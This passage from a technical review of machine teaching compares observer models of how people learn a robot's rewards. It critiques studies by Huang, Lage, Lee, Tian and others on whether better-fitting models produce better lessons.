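Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, began with the standard model, which makes the probability of a route proportional to exp(reward). This formula mishandles near-duplicates. If one good route passes an obstacle on the left and an equally good one passes it on the right, each has a probability of 50%. With two more routes on the right, almost the same as the first, the left route drops to 25%. Their alternative, LESS, divides each route's weight by its total similarity s to all the routes available:

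P(x) ∝ exp(R(x)) / Σ_x′ s(x, x′)

Under LESS, three similar routes share the probability that one would have had. In an online study, 47.5% of people chose the left route when there was one route on each side, and 41% chose it when there were three on the right. For the second case, the standard model had predicted 23% and LESS had predicted 47.5%.

The same flaw affects the rescaled observers of the delivery robot. Suppose the two-action detour is available on both sides of the mud, and the robot takes the left one. The mirror-image route gives the observer no new information about mud, but it changes the rescaled likelihoods. With λ = 1, the belief in a penalty of 5 falls from 0.49 to 0.43, and the belief in a penalty of 1 rises from 0.14 to 0.19. Counting the two detours as one, as LESS does, restores the original beliefs.

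Bobu and colleagues tested whether the better-fitting model also inferred rewards better. They simulated people who followed either LESS or the standard model and had a robot infer their rewards using both models. Over 1,200 sets of demonstrations of each kind, the robot gave more probability to the true reward when it used the model that had produced the behavior. This supports using LESS if real people behave as it describes.

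The evidence from real people was mixed. Twelve participants guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Nobody knew their true rewards, so Bobu and colleagues could not measure which model was more accurate, only how much the inferences varied when the robot compared a demonstration with different random samples of routes. From single demonstrations, LESS was more consistent on two of three tasks, mainly when the samples were small. From all twelve demonstrations together, the standard model was more consistent.

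Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found a case where the better-fitting model did not help. They call a person who only does a task literal, and one who is showing it, like half the participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments, pedagogic. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching. If U is how well the pair does, then

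U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The proof has three steps. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. Second, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So wrongly assuming that people aren't teaching is safer than wrongly assuming that they are.

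Milli and Dragan then gave both robots the colored-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. Yet the pedagogic model predicted those people's moves better, and it fit 70% of them better individually. The other 30% explain part of the result. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in those simulations, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A blend of the two models fit people far better than either alone, but using it didn't improve the pedagogic robot's inferences.

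They also constructed a small example in which the better-fitting model infers worse. Three people have reward A, and two of them do behavior 1 and one does behavior 2. Six people have reward B, and two of them do behavior 2 and four do behavior 3. An accurate model states exactly these frequencies. An inaccurate one reverses them for B, so that behavior 2 is twice as common as behavior 3. The nine behaviors are four times as probable under the accurate model. But if a robot starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely, it gives the nine true rewards a joint probability of 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the inaccurate one. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the last figure, which would reverse the comparison.)

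The accurate model does worse because the robot's prior is wrong. B is twice as common as A, and the inaccurate model's mistake happens to make up for that. With the right prior, the accurate model would also reach 0.148. Similarly, if a robot that teaches is wrong about what people believe beforehand, or about how they turn beliefs into answers, a worse observer model might cancel the error.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But in their proof, the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot observes, which they think is unlikely in practice. They also show that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in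 the reward weights is at most a constant times the model's error. In simulations with biased players, and in a moon-landing game based on data from 10 people, better models of the player led to better estimates of the reward.

This is good news for robots that learn, but it applies less well to robots that teach. A search for the best examples tends to find the sets that the model most overrates, whereas a person demonstrating a task doesn't pick the actions that the robot's model gets most wrong. The game experiment also improved the model by gradually blending it with an imitation of the players, so every change moved it straight toward the truth. Rival observer models are usually wrong in different ways, so one can fit better overall but be less accurate about the examples that the robot would choose.

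*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong type of irrationality, such as random mistakes in someone who is really a short-sighted planner, severely harmed a robot's inferences. Assuming the right type with the wrong parameter often still beat the standard model. For teaching, though, the delivery robot and moth cases suggest that a wrong parameter can do harm even when the type is right, because the parameter also determines when the robot stops.

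## Teaching experiments that put rival observer models to the test

Simulations show how a lesson planned for the wrong observer model can fail, but not whether it fails with people. To find out, researchers can plan one lesson for each rival model, teach each lesson to a different group, and test everyone on the same new situations. If they also score the models on people's answers, they can see whether the best-fitting model produced the best lesson. Huang and colleagues' driving study comes closest to both comparing the lessons and scoring the models.

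### Six lessons about one car

Huang and colleagues taught people the driving style of a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. The car has two options in each of three kinds of situation. When it merges, it can go in front of the other vehicle or behind it. When it is stuck behind the vehicle, it can stay there or pass. When the vehicle is tailgating it, it can speed up or change lanes.

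Huang and colleagues planned one lesson for the exact observer and one for each of the five approximate observers. They recruited 191 people online and showed each one a single lesson, one drive at a time. They excluded 30 people who afterwards couldn't name the two goals the car might have had, which left 161, or about 27 per lesson.

The test was multiple choice because people find it easier to drive like themselves than like someone else. It had six new situations, one for each maneuver. In each, people saw four routes, two for each of the two possible maneuvers. They picked the route that best matched the car's style and rated how well each one matched from 1 to 7. Someone guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time, and someone who knew only which maneuver the car would choose would be right half the time.

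The score for each answer was the person's confidence if they were right, and minus their confidence if they were wrong. Someone who guesses on every question averages −0.5 with a confidence of 1 and −3.5 with a confidence of 7, so chance performance is below zero. The score also mixes how well people know the car with how well they know their own limits. Someone who gets four of the six right, with a confidence of 3 when right and 7 when wrong, averages −0.33, while someone who gets only three right, with a confidence of 5 when right and 2 when wrong, averages 1.5.

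The lessons planned for observers who judge by path did best and those planned for observers who judge by reward did worst, although the effect of the distance measure was only marginal (p = 0.07). It made no clear difference whether the observer discarded candidate rewards or only lowered their probability. The best lesson, planned for the threshold observer who judges by path, beat the exact observer's lesson (p = 0.025). The other four lessons did about as well as the exact observer's.

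That lesson consisted of a single drive. Each of the 1,000 candidate rewards would have produced a slightly different route in that situation, so the exact observer needed only that drive. The other lessons were longer, but length doesn't seem to explain why one of them won, because the number of drives people saw was almost unrelated to their scores (r = 0.03).

The p-value overstates the evidence for the winning lesson, because Huang and colleagues chose to compare that lesson with the exact observer's after seeing that it had the highest average of the five. Multiplying the p-value by five to correct for the five possible comparisons gives 0.125, though this correction is somewhat too strict because all five involve the same exact-observer group. With 27 people per lesson, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so it could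 have missed smaller ones. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per lesson.

### Showing every maneuver

People also learn something from watching a robot that doesn't plan its examples. To measure how much, Huang and colleagues showed eight randomly chosen drives to 33 more people and kept the 28 who passed the attention check. The examples chosen to teach the path-based threshold observer did better than the random drives, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The single drive chosen for the exact observer seemed to do worse than the random ones.

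A random set can be unusually good or bad, so the researchers generated 1,000 sets, ranked them by the probability the exact observer would give the true weights, and used the median set. This precaution can't have helped much. With that set, the exact observer put all its probability on the true weights, so at least half of the 1,000 sets must have tied for the best score. A set could be of little use to people and still rank in the middle.

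Huang and colleagues found that people did well on a test if their lesson had included the maneuver the test called for. If the lesson had shown only the opposite maneuver, people did worse than if it had shown neither. Someone who has only seen the car merge in front of others seems to conclude that it always does. For each lesson and test, Huang and colleagues counted the drives that showed the right maneuver or, if there were none, took minus the number of drives that showed the opposite one. This measure had a correlation of 0.83 with people's average scores. They devised it after looking at the same scores, however, so it needed a test on new people.

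The delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose its mud penalty were 5. A single detour of four extra actions would convince the exact observer, since it rules out penalties of 1 and 3, and the search would stop there. A person who copies what they have seen would then expect a detour even where it takes six extra actions, but the robot would drive through the mud.

For the new test, Huang and colleagues changed what the search maximizes to

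P(θ⋆ | x₁, …, xₙ) + ν · (number of maneuver types shown)

where ν is 0 as long as some example still raises the first term appreciably, and 1 after that. The search therefore teaches the weights first and then fills in the missing maneuvers, using whichever example the observer model rates highest. They combined this rule with the path-based threshold observer. As a comparison, another group saw one random drive for each of the eight maneuver types, including two types in which the other car doesn't matter. They recruited 63 people for these two lessons and kept 53.

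| Lesson | Compared with eight random drives |
|---|---|
| Exact observer, one drive | apparently worse |
| Path-based threshold observer | not significantly better (p = 0.23) |
| One random drive per maneuver type | not significantly better (p = 0.159) |
| Path-based threshold observer, every maneuver covered | better (p = 0.049) |

Huang concludes that the robot needs both the right observer model and full coverage. But each row compares a lesson with the random drives, not with another lesson. If the groups were similar in size and spread, the p-value would be about 0.6 for the difference between the last two rows and about 0.4 for the difference between the second and last rows. The only direct analysis of coverage contains a misprint. It reports an F statistic of 1.82 with a p-value of 0.07, but that F corresponds to a p-value of 0.18, while a t statistic of 1.82 would correspond to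 0.07. The experiment is fair evidence that a lesson with both the right observer model and full coverage beats random drives, but it can't show how much the observer model contributed.

### The best-fitting observer taught nobody

Huang also checked how well the models predicted people's ratings. For every route in the tests, each model gives a probability that the car would take it, and Huang correlated these probabilities with the average rating from people who had seen the same lesson. The correlations were:

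- 0.34 to 0.40 for the five approximate observers
- 0.40 for the exemplar observer
- 0.40 to 0.61 for the hybrid observers, which combine an approximate observer with the exemplar observer

The correlations for the five approximate observers are too close to rank them. If the analysis included all nine lessons in the study, it had 216 average ratings, and a correlation of 0.4 from that many points has a standard error of about 0.06, which is as large as the whole spread among the five. Huang reports only a range for the five and no correlation for the exact observer, so these correlations don't show whether the observer used to produce the best lesson fitted people better than the exact observer did.

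These numbers might also change if Huang fitted τ and λ to people's answers instead of using the rule of thumb described earlier. The same ratings could be used to fit the parameters on some people and score the models on others.

The hybrid observers had a different advantage, because they were scored on ratings from the same studies that had inspired them. Huang proposed them because the coverage results suggested that people don't expect maneuvers they haven't seen. A hybrid observer gives no probability to an unseen maneuver, so it was bound to capture that pattern. In the 2019 journal version of the study, Huang and colleagues describe this as a stronger model of how people learn. That may be right, but it needs a test on new ratings.

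Huang never used a hybrid observer to choose examples, so the model that fitted best was not tested in teaching. The coverage experiment is an indirect substitute for that test. A robot planning for a hybrid observer would have to show every type of maneuver, since the observer would otherwise rule some of them out, and the coverage rule also makes the robot show every type. But a robot planning for the hybrid would also choose how often to show each maneuver and in which situations, so that the observer could correctly predict what the car would do in as many new situations as possible. The coverage rule requires only one example of each type.

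### When people copy

Lage and colleagues taught people with lessons planned for either an exemplar observer or a reward-inferring one. Each of the 147 participants, recruited online, saw one lesson about either the simulated HIV treatment or the grid of colored squares. After a quiz on the instructions and three practice questions, participants predicted the policy's action in nine new situations, for a bonus of up to a dollar, and then wrote down how they had made their predictions.

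In the HIV task, Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood markers so that people couldn't use medical knowledge. Afterwards, 78% of people described some form of copying, such as looking for the example with the most similar blood tests. Only one person described anything like inferring a goal. People predicted correctly 45% of the time after the lesson planned for the exemplar observer and 33% of the time after the other lesson. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

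The simulations from the previous section had predicted 67% and 33% for an exemplar learner. People with the wrong lesson did exactly as badly as predicted, but people with the right lesson gained only about a third of what the simulated learner gained. Part of the difference between the lessons may come from their layout, because one showed twelve separate situations and the other showed sequences of three consecutive treatments. People comparing bar charts could well find separate charts easier to use.

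The results for the grid were quite different. 15% of people described copying, 27% described inferring a reward, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. People were about equally accurate after either lesson, scoring 38% with the one planned for the exemplar observer and 37% with the other. Guessing would give 20%.

The lessons made no difference even among people who described inferring a reward, so the lack of an overall effect does not seem to come from each lesson helping one kind of person and hurting the other. The simulated reward-inferring learner, by contrast, scored 100% after the lesson designed for it and 22% after the other. One person wrote that the computer always seemed to be working toward a blue square. People who already expect the agent to be going somewhere may be able to form that idea almost as easily from scattered arrows as from connected routes.

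The 20 people who described inferring a reward were right 66% of the time, and the 11 who described copying were right 27% of the time. These groups are small, and as in Narayan's study, people who had understood the agent may have found it easier to write about its goals. Some of the other participants thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to color, and choosing one observer model over the other would not have corrected that belief.

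One researcher classified the descriptions and a second checked the result, which is less demanding than having two people classify them independently. Lage and colleagues relied on these descriptions to decide which observer fitted people. They could also have fitted both observers to the 1,323 predictions people made and checked whether each person's better-fitting observer matched that person's description.

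### A good lesson from a wrong model

Teaching results might serve as evidence about how people learn. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) taught people to sort objects into categories. They modeled a learner who categorizes each object by recalling a few examples, which vary from one occasion to the next. The best lessons for this learner leave out confusing cases, and people did learn better from these idealized lessons than from random ones.

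To see why, suppose the delivery robot goes around three quarters of the patches that take two extra actions to avoid, and drives through the rest because the way around is too steep. A person who has seen a representative sample and recalls one example at random will expect a detour at an ordinary patch, one without a steep way around, only 75% of the time. If they recall three examples and follow the majority, they will expect it 84% of the time. If they have seen only ordinary patches, they will always expect it. This is compatible with Huang's result on coverage, since a lesson can include a clear case of every maneuver and leave out the confusing cases.

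Patil and colleagues argue that a machine teacher's recommendations work better the more accurate its model of the learner is, and they propose using this as a new way to select models. A researcher would plan lessons with each candidate model and prefer the one whose lesson teaches people best.

The driving study shows the weakness of this method. The lesson that worked best was planned for an observer that judges by path and keeps any reward that nearly fits, and perhaps people do reason like that. But in Huang's simulations, lessons planned for path-based observers also worked best across different kinds of learner, so this lesson could have worked best even if people reason in some other way. Huang also suggests that people may have missed the car's acceleration, which is hard to notice in a video. Simulated learners who ignored acceleration also learned best from this lesson, so its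 success may reflect what people couldn't see rather than how they update their beliefs. A model that correctly predicts people's particular mistakes after each lesson has much better support than one whose lesson merely does well.

Robustness is an advantage for someone who just needs a good lesson. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposes a way to judge, before running an experiment, whether a new way of teaching is likely to help. The method is to simulate each lesson with several models of the student and treat a new lesson as promising if it does better under every model. For the delivery robot, the ten-example lesson takes longer than the two-example one but never does worse, whether the learner is exact or reward-based.

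This method would have selected the path-based lessons in the driving study, whereas the correlations with people's ratings didn't separate the approximate observers at all. One case isn't much evidence, but it suggests that when several models fit people about equally badly, testing lessons on all of them works better than choosing the model with a slightly higher score. The method can't select a lesson for the HIV task, where each lesson was better for one kind of learner and worse for the other, so researchers first had to find out how people learn.

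### Checking on the learner during the lesson

A robot can depend less on its observer model if it checks what people have understood while it teaches. In *Faster teaching by POMDP planning*, Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2011) treat teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe planning when some facts are hidden, here what the student knows. The teacher keeps a probability for each possible state of the student's knowledge. Each action, such as showing an example or asking a question, takes time and changes those probabilities. The best plan depends on the teacher's assumptions about how students learn.

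Suppose the delivery robot has to teach a person two examples, the detour it takes and the one it refuses. If the person grasps every example the first time, the best plan is to show each one once and ask nothing. If each showing works only half the time, a robot that never asks questions has to show each example five times, or ten showings in total, to be at least 90% sure that the person has grasped both. A robot that asks a question after every showing and moves on after a correct answer needs four showings and four questions on average, and if the answers are reliable, it can be certain that the person has grasped both.

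Rafferty and colleagues considered three models of how students learn. *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016), the longer version of this work, reports simulations and experiments with people under different assumed models. In two concept-learning tasks, planned teaching could speed up learning compared with a baseline. That supports planning, but judging the student models also requires comparing the plans made under each.

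Qian and colleagues built a similar allowance for inattention into their system. The system starts by assuming that a person takes in an example with probability 0.5, and later replaces this with the share of quiz questions the person has answered correctly. In their experiment, they taught 30 university students what a robot does, then told them that a software update might have changed its behavior. Half of the students then saw personalized examples, and the other half saw examples that didn't depend on their quiz answers.

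At the end, the students ranked the robot's priorities. Those with personalized examples averaged 86% on the navigation task and 88% on the rescue task, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. The gap on the navigation task is surprising, because the system had seldom recovered the beliefs people were given on that task. Either rough estimates are good enough for choosing examples, or something else about the personalized examples helped. The comparison group's examples were not adapted to anybody, so some of the gap may reflect a weak set of examples. Both groups' lessons assumed that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the experiment can't show whether that is the right model.

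Lee and colleagues added tests to their lessons because, in their earlier study, carefully chosen examples had helped people with the ideas that came late in the lesson but hurt them on the early ones, perhaps because the lesson moved on too quickly. Their newer system represents a person's possible beliefs as a set of weighted candidate rewards, called particles. Every example and every wrong answer changes the weights. If the person's answers contradict what the system expected and almost all of the weight disappears as a result, the system resets the particles.

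Most of the 43% drop in regret reported earlier came from the harder game, with a skateboard, where average regret was 0.33 with tests, corrections and extra examples and 0.62 with examples alone. The overall averages imply regrets of about 0.15 and 0.22 for the delivery game. Lee and colleagues don't separate the benefit of a better observer model from that of the tests. The group that only saw examples got a lesson planned in advance by the earlier method, which tracks how far the examples shrink the set of possible rewards. The group with the most feedback got lessons that depended on both the particle model and tests. Separating the two effects would require running the same tests and corrections with an exact observer in place of the particles. Lee and colleagues also measured only people's performance and opinions, not how well the particle model predicted people's answers.

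### Learning the update rule from people

Unlike the lessons described so far, those in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) came from an observer model that the researchers had already fitted to people, though it modeled how people learn the way a robot moves, not what it values. People used hand gestures in front of a webcam to steer a robot arm to four points on a table. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift to one side, and people had to learn to compensate.

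Tian and colleagues didn't assume that people use Bayes' rule or any other particular rule. They described the person's belief about the arm at time t as a set of numbers bₜ, and used a neural network f to predict how it changes:

bₜ₊₁ = f(b₀, everything the person has seen and done so far)

Nobody can observe b, but a person's commands depend on it. Someone who thinks the arm drifts to the left, for example, will aim to the right. Tian and colleagues assumed that people usually choose the command that would be best if their current belief were true. They then used maximum likelihood to fit the learning rule, finding the network and starting belief that made people's actual commands most probable. This would normally be far too slow, because every new belief calls for a new plan, so they approximated the arm's movements as linear and the person's goals as quadratic, which gives a formula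 for the probability of each command.

They fitted the network to the commands of 12 people who had learned to steer the arm without help. Then they let the arm plan how to teach 10 others. The arm executed the average of the person's command and its own. It chose its own command to bring the predicted belief close to the truth while changing the person's command as little as possible. The arm exaggerated its drift at first, which made the drift easier to notice, and later followed the person more closely.

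Each of the 10 people also steered an arm that didn't teach, with the drift in a different direction, and half of them used that arm first. People's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with the teaching arm (p = 0.001), but they rated their own performance and understanding about the same in both conditions, which agrees with what Lee and colleagues found.

The experiment shows that a fitted model of learning can be good enough to teach people who played no part in the fitting. But Tian and colleagues compared this teaching only with no teaching, so the fitted rule may not have been needed. An arm that always exaggerated its drift for the first few seconds, or one that planned for a Bayesian learner, might have done as well. The researchers also measured people's commands while the arm was still intervening, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would last.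 All 22 participants had technical backgrounds, and the network learned one rule for everybody.

The method would carry over to rewards if researchers replaced the commands with route predictions. They could ask one group to predict the delivery robot's route after each example, fit an update rule to the answers, and use the rule to choose examples for a second group. Fitting a neural network this way might be hard, because people give far fewer predictions in an hour than steering commands, and 12 people's answers would hardly be enough. The observer models have only one or two parameters each, so a small study could fit them.

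### Fit and teaching side by side

To show that a better-fitting observer model also leads to better teaching, a study needs at least two models, a measure of how well each describes people, and a group taught using each.

| Study | Observers that planned lessons | Evidence on how people learn | Teaching result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, driving | Exact and five approximate | Approximate observers fit about equally; hybrid fits best | One approximate observer beat the exact one; hybrid untested |
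| Lage and colleagues, HIV treatment | Exemplar and reward-inferring | 78% described copying | Exemplar lesson better, 45% against 33% |
| Lage and colleagues, grid | Exemplar and reward-inferring | 27% described inferring a reward, 15% copying | No difference, 38% against 37% |
| Qian and colleagues | One, with and without personalization | Recovered few beliefs exactly | Personalized lessons better |
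| Lee and colleagues | Two, but only one had tests | Not measured | Lessons with tests better |
| Tian and colleagues | One, fitted to other people | Used for fitting only | Better than no teaching |

Only the first three rows can bear on whether the observer model that describes people better also produces the better lesson. In the HIV task, it did. In the grid task, more people described inferring a reward than copying, but the lesson planned for reward-inferrers was no better. The driving study compares the most observer models, but its approximate ones fitted people too similarly for fit to predict which lesson would work best, and the one that fitted best had no lesson.
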